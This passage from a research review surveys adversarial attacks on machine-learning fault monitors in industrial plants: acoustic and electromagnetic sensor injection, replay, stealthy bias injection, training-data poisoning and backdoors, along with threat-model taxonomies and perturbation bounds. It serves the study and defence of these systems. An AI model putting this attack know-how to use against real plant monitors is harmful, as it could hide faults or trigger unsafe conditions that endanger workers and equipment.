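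Some of the figures also conflict. Xie gives the accuracy under attack as 58.3% in the results but 39.5% in the discussion, where 39.5 is the size of the fall. Xie also lists the 22.6-point drop under random noise as statistically insignificant, although the reported spread of the measurements is less than two points. These problems make the study weak evidence for a precise success rate. Xie's proposed defences, which include shielding and adversarial training, are untested.

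### Digital and physical success rates

The studies measure different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Study | Access the attacker needs | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassett and colleagues | Model weights, all positions and the expected signal | Simulation | Accuracy fell from 96–98% to about 0% |
| Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues | The machine or its sensor, but not the model | Physical, one working fan | No success rate, since the interventions had no correct label |
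| *Deceiving Defect Detection* | Model training, then the data or the structure | Digital and physical | 85.7–98.2% digital, 51.8% physical |
| CEA-List | Model training, then the data or the structure | Digital and physical | Over 90% digital, over 80% physical |
| Xie | Model weights and a position near the wearer | Reported as physical | Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3%, with the chosen label in 25.2% of cases |

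Only the CEA-List team compared digital and physical attacks on the same kind of system. The gap between their success rates was at least 34 percentage points in 2025 and roughly ten in 2026. A low physical success rate may therefore be due more to the attack being an early attempt than to a lasting physical limit.

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra et al., 2026) reviews 127 papers on attacks against models that process signals over time or make sequences of decisions. Digital attacks succeeded in 85–98% of cases. Attacks on real hardware succeeded in 70–97%, but were tested only on WiFi and radar sensing. The two ranges overlap considerably, so the larger difference between digital and physical attacks is in how many kinds of sensor they have been tested on.

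Of the sensors in the review, wearable motion sensors, mostly MEMS accelerometers and gyroscopes, are the most similar to vibration sensors. Kurniawan and colleagues describe physical attacks on models that use them as "entirely unvalidated". Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a fitness tracker register false steps. This showed that sound can falsify the sensor's readings, but it did not show that a perturbation computed against a learned model still works when delivered physically through the sensor.

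## How the channels fit the attackers assumed in machine learning

Two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different risks. Xie's radio attacker and Chen and Yan's software attacker both knew the network's weights, but only the software attacker could write directly to the network's input. To compare such results, researchers state a threat model, which lists their assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and has access to, when the attack takes place and how large a change is allowed.

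### Goal, timing, access and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current NIST taxonomy, in which an attacker may want to stop others from using a system, make it give particular wrong answers, or extract private information such as its training data. An attacker who causes false alarms until staff ignore a bearing monitor has in effect stopped them from using it, while one who hides a cracked bearing race wants the monitor to give a particular wrong answer.

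Evasion attacks happen while a model is in use, and poisoning attacks happen during training. A backdoor attack involves both stages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it is the only published kind of attack that requires control of both the training data and the inputs the model later receives.

They describe access through six capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the deployed model. The fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can change training examples but not their labels. It would apply to someone who disturbs a sensor while an engineer records a healthy machine. The engineer correctly labels the file "healthy" without knowing that the recording contains the disturbance.

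The taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know, and it adds a grey-box attacker between white-box and black-box. A grey-box attacker might know a network's design but not its weights, or have data similar to its training data. The attacker that Lee and colleagues call "black-box" is grey-box by this standard, because it had labelled recordings from the target's own dataset. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. They say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

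Their taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity. The 2026 intrusions, in which people rewrote control logic and displays, fall under cybersecurity. A replay probably does too, since it would work just as well against a human analyst. The boundary isn't sharp, though. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything against the model. An attacker at a plant might well prefer similarly crude methods.

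### Insiders and outsiders in structural monitoring

Champneys and colleagues wrote a threat model specifically for structural health monitoring. They divide the routes of attack into three domains:

- **Data acquisition** covers the physical security of the sensors. An attacker could install an impostor sensor, feed false inputs to a real one or eavesdrop on its data, either in use or while engineers are collecting training data.
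- **Data storage** covers break-ins, physical or over a network, that expose training data or the model.
- **Model implementation** covers leaks of the model's structure and parameters. Insiders are the main concern, but espionage or tricking an employee could have the same result.

The threats emphasised in the scheme for storage and implementation are mostly about what an attacker could learn. Sound, force and electromagnetic interference all fall under data acquisition, so the scheme does little to distinguish the physical channels.

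Champneys and colleagues treat a white-box attack mainly as simulating an insider with access to all three domains, and a black-box attack as the work of an outsider who can query the model. The match is imperfect because a maintenance technician is an insider who can loosen a sensor but probably has never seen the model's weights, while an outsider may be able to download the weights of a published network. Champneys and colleagues acknowledge the second case. They also point out that public authorities could require open designs to keep substandard or malicious monitoring systems off bridges, but that this would make white-box attacks easier.

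Attacks also differ in how often the attacker queries the model. In a one-time attack, the attacker inserts altered inputs without querying it. In an iterative attack, the attacker submits many inputs and uses the answers to improve them, which gives more convincing results but takes more computation and is more likely to expose the attacker. Champneys and colleagues cite an argument that limiting queries easily defeats any attack that needs many thousands of them. That protection has weakened, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

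Queries through a physical channel are slow, however. If a monitor gives one diagnosis a minute, 1,000 diagnoses take about 17 hours. The attacker would have to see every diagnosis, perhaps on the operator display, and the machine would have to run steadily enough for the diagnoses to be comparable. One-time attacks therefore seem much more plausible than query-based attacks for sound and force.

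### Reading data and altering data

In control engineering, *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes each attack along three axes: the attacker's prior knowledge of the system, ability to read its data, and ability to alter its data or the process itself.

| Attack | Prior knowledge of the system | Reads data | Alters data or process |
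|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Yes | No |
| Denial of service | None | No | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None | Yes | Replaces data on channels already recorded |
| Bias injection | Limited | No | Adds a constant error |
| Zero-dynamics | Perfect model of the process | No | Changes commands to actuators |
| Covert | Full | Yes | Changes readings and commands |

Teixeira and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to drive the process into an unsafe state without setting off the alarm, and they staged four such scenarios on a laboratory system of four water tanks. A zero-dynamics attack uses commands that move the process without changing its readings. In bias injection, the attacker introduces an error gradually so that the residual stays below the alarm threshold.

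"Knowledge" here means knowledge of the equations of the process, its controller and its anomaly detector, whereas a white-box attacker in machine learning knows the weights of a classifier. An engineer could know a pump's dynamics thoroughly and know nothing about the classifier that diagnoses its bearings. Stuxnet's replay required no knowledge of the process, but damaging the centrifuges did require it. Teixeira and colleagues infer that the developers knew a reasonable amount about both the physical equipment and the computers.

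Whether an attacker can read the data deserves more attention than it usually gets in work on vibration. To use Chen and Yan's method on a live system, an attacker would have to know the model's weights and both read and alter each window. That makes the attack close to a covert attack, the type that needs the most resources. Someone who only plays sound at a sensor can alter the data but not read it. Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead a model on most inputs, which would remove the need to read the live signal.

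### The channels compared

In the table, the terms are those of the signal equation r = Q(g(s + f) + n) + m.

| Channel | Term changed | Evasion or poisoning | Plausible knowledge | Precision of control | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural noise | s, f, g or n, plus rounding in Q | Neither, if the definition requires intent | None | None | Measurements on real machines, and tests with added noise |
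| Force or sound | f | Usually evasion | The sensor's resonance, seldom the model | Mostly disruption, with some steering | Laboratory tests, mainly on consumer MEMS sensors |
| Electromagnetic interference | n | Usually evasion | The wiring and amplifier, seldom the model | From disruption to chosen false readings | Laboratory tests on medical devices, cameras and other sensors |
| Altered data | m | Evasion | None for a replay, the model or a substitute for a computed change | Any value the file format can store | Real intrusions with replayed readings, and computed changes in research |
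| Altered training data | None in use, but the model's weights change | Poisoning, including backdoors | Some knowledge of how and when the plant trains its model | Exact for the data, indirect for the model | Experiments, such as CEA-List's backdoor on a metal plate |

In most rows of the table, channels that give the attacker more control also require access deeper inside the plant. An intruder who reaches the data system is best placed to use a computed perturbation but needs it least, because they can simply replay a recording of the machine running normally.

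The evidence for force, sound and electromagnetic interference comes mostly from other kinds of equipment. Barua and Al Faruque list 15 notable sensor attacks. Eight used sound or ultrasound and two used electromagnetic interference, but none of the 15 targeted a sensor used to diagnose a machine.

*Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (2025) describes four attacks that alter the readings of a simulated small power grid: adding a constant error, adding noise, replacing the data and replaying old data. The researchers set the difficulty of these attacks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and used the values to weight hard examples in training. Ranking replay above noise is consistent with the tests on water networks, in which a complete replay in the original order defeated detectors that caught cruder falsifications.

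Disturbances through these channels are usually evasion attacks, but sound or interference could also poison a model without anyone breaking into the training files. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor while this data is being collected can train the detector to treat them as normal later. The attacker would have to keep up the disturbance until the next retraining, and the operators would have to accept the recordings as normal. The same thing can happen by accident if a sensor works loose shortly before engineers collect new training data.

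### Limits on size and limits on shape

Most researchers limit a perturbation δ by its size, or norm. They allow every change that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon$$

With p = 2, the bound limits the perturbation's energy. With p = 1, it limits the sum of the absolute changes to all samples, and as p approaches infinity, it limits the largest change to any one sample. Unlike the bound, a physical channel restricts the shape of the perturbation.

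A proof that no change within the bound alters the model's answer also covers every physical disturbance whose effect on the input stays within the bound, whether it comes from a pump, a loudspeaker or an intruder. If some change within the bound does alter the answer, though, it may have a shape that no pump or loudspeaker can produce.

The structure between a vibrating source and a sensor gives a simple example. Let P be the most the source can produce, as the 2-norm of its vibration, and let H(ν) again be the share that reaches the sensor at frequency ν. The perturbations D that the source can deliver then satisfy

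$$\sum_\nu \frac{|D(\nu)|^2}{|H(\nu)|^2} \le P^2$$

Suppose all the vibration gets through at one frequency and only 1% at another. The source can then deliver a change of size up to P at the first frequency but only up to P/100 at the second. A norm bound that includes every change the source can deliver needs ε = P, so it also allows a change of size P at the second frequency. A model vulnerable only to that change would fail the test, although this attacker could never produce it.

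Two bounds with the same total budget can describe different attackers. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) caps the total absolute change to an image at B and the change to any single value at c. If B is 10 and c is 1, an attacker can use the whole budget by changing as few as ten values, but if c is 0.1, using it all requires changing at least 100.

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) attacked simulated neural networks that decode 5G signals. Each perturbation was a set of 3,584 complex numbers, limited only in total power and added directly at the receiver's antennas. A real jammer would have to transmit through its own radio channel, which would restrict the perturbations it could produce and might let the receiver estimate that channel. Saini and colleagues also assumed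 perfect timing. They are unusually clear about these limits, and describe their result as "a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than a realizable over-the-air attack". The same caution applies to most perturbations that researchers have computed against vibration models.

Their experiments also show why a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. Standard gradient attacks did hardly any better than random noise of the same power, because the gradient almost vanished inside the error-correcting decoder. Attacks that avoided this problem increased the share of wrongly decoded blocks by a factor of ten to ten thousand within the same norm bound.

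How much physical limits matter depends on the system. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) tested five network designs on four public datasets of WiFi signals disturbed by people's movement. In some tests, the perturbation had to keep the correlations across frequency, space and time that a real radio channel would impose. Attacks then succeeded far less often and took much more computation, and the paper concludes that unconstrained attacks substantially overestimate the risk over the air. Because the tests used recorded data, the constraints are only a model of what a transmitter could do.

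Normalisation can also make a perturbation impossible. Many systems subtract each window's average and divide by its standard deviation before classifying it, so every window that reaches the network has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attack adds 0.1 to every value after this step, the average becomes 0.1. No real signal could cause this, because normalisation would have removed the offset. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, found that ignoring such steps can make estimates of robustness severely wrong. They included normalisation in the model under attack, so they could search for perturbations to the raw signal.

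Normalisation also affects what a proof covers. If a machine vibrates a tenth as much as usual, dividing by the standard deviation makes the same small electrical disturbance about ten times larger at the network's input. A disturbance that was within the proven bound at full load may then exceed it.

Some researchers use the variation seen in normal operation to limit the perturbations an attacker can make. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of jamming detection in industrial wireless networks, sets its largest perturbation at the variation observed in the radio channel, on the grounds that anything larger would stand out. Under the strongest attack, its classifier labelled fewer than 2.2% of windows "benign". For vibration, this approach would allow large perturbations, because changes in speed and load alone make normal readings vary a great deal.

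*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) requires altered readings to preserve linear relations between sensors and actuators, learned from normal data. With the same limit on the size of the changes, the attack was 91.2% effective on data from the SWaT water-system testbed and 25.6% effective on data from another, WADI. How much such relations restrict an attacker can therefore vary widely between systems. The relations also describe which readings look normal, and a given source of disturbance may not be able to produce all of those readings. An intruder who edits data can satisfy the relations exactly, but a loudspeaker next to one sensor may have no way to change the other readings to match.

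### Whether accidental noise is adversarial

Researchers disagree on whether a perturbation needs an attacker behind it. Champneys and colleagues define adversarial examples as deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on availability and integrity as "deliberate interference", and exclude from their taxonomy failures unrelated to adversarial use, such as ordinary inaccuracy. But Chen and Yan use one measure of cost for both malicious and environmental disturbances. They expect a model that withstands deliberate attacks to also cope much better with random disturbances.

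The best argument for the broader use comes from CERN, where Fink and colleagues tested a network without assuming an attacker. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles away from its beam, and each crystal works only within a narrow range of angles. Operators rotate each crystal while two monitors record beam losses, and the network labels windows of the recording to help them find the right angle. A wrong label could lead them to stop at a poor angle, or to miss the best one and have to repeat the scan.

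The disturbances are electronic noise, which differs between the monitors, and fluctuations of the beam, which affect both. Fink and colleagues write the perturbation at time t in monitor c as

$$\delta_{t,c} = \varepsilon_c^{\text{com}}\,\delta_t^{\text{com}} + \varepsilon_c^{\text{ind}}\,\delta_{t,c}^{\text{ind}}$$

The first part of the perturbation has the same shape in both monitors, while the second can differ. Each ε limits the size of one part, and the limits for electronic noise are based on the noise's standard deviation. Gradient attacks then searched for the most harmful combination. Further training on the altered examples raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without lowering accuracy on clean data. Some wrong answers persisted over neighbouring windows, which matters because operators look at trends and would probably ignore a single odd label.

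A vibration monitor could use the same approach, treating pump vibration that reaches two accelerometers as the shared part and noise in each cable as the separate part. The search might find a harmful combination of the two that engineers never recorded, which is useful to know about whether or not anyone intends to cause it.

The objection is that worst-case tests are a poor guide to how often noise will cause errors, because random noise is far less effective than a chosen perturbation. For a linear model, if a window is five times as far from the decision boundary as the noise typically pushes it, the chance that the noise changes the answer is about 3 in 10 million. At 21,000 windows an hour, that is about one wrong answer a week, which any averaging over time would remove. An attacker who knew the weights and could edit the input could change the answer every time, with a perturbation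 only 11% as strong as the noise. A worst-case test would correctly rate this model as highly vulnerable to the attacker, but that rating would badly overstate the risk from noise.

Unlike a motor drive, an attacker can also adapt, and might look for another way in if engineers filter out the interference.

It seems best to call a test adversarial if it searches for the worst case, and to reserve "attack" for deliberate acts by a person. Failing such a test is a reason to examine the model, but it isn't evidence that ordinary noise will often mislead the model or that anyone is trying to mislead it.

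Staff in a working plant may be unable to tell an attack from a fault by the readings alone. Teixeira and colleagues represent a physical attack on a process with the same mathematical term that engineers use for a fault, and they note that staff may mistake a denial-of-service attack for a poor network connection. Staff at the Saudi plant that Triton hit blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical problem.
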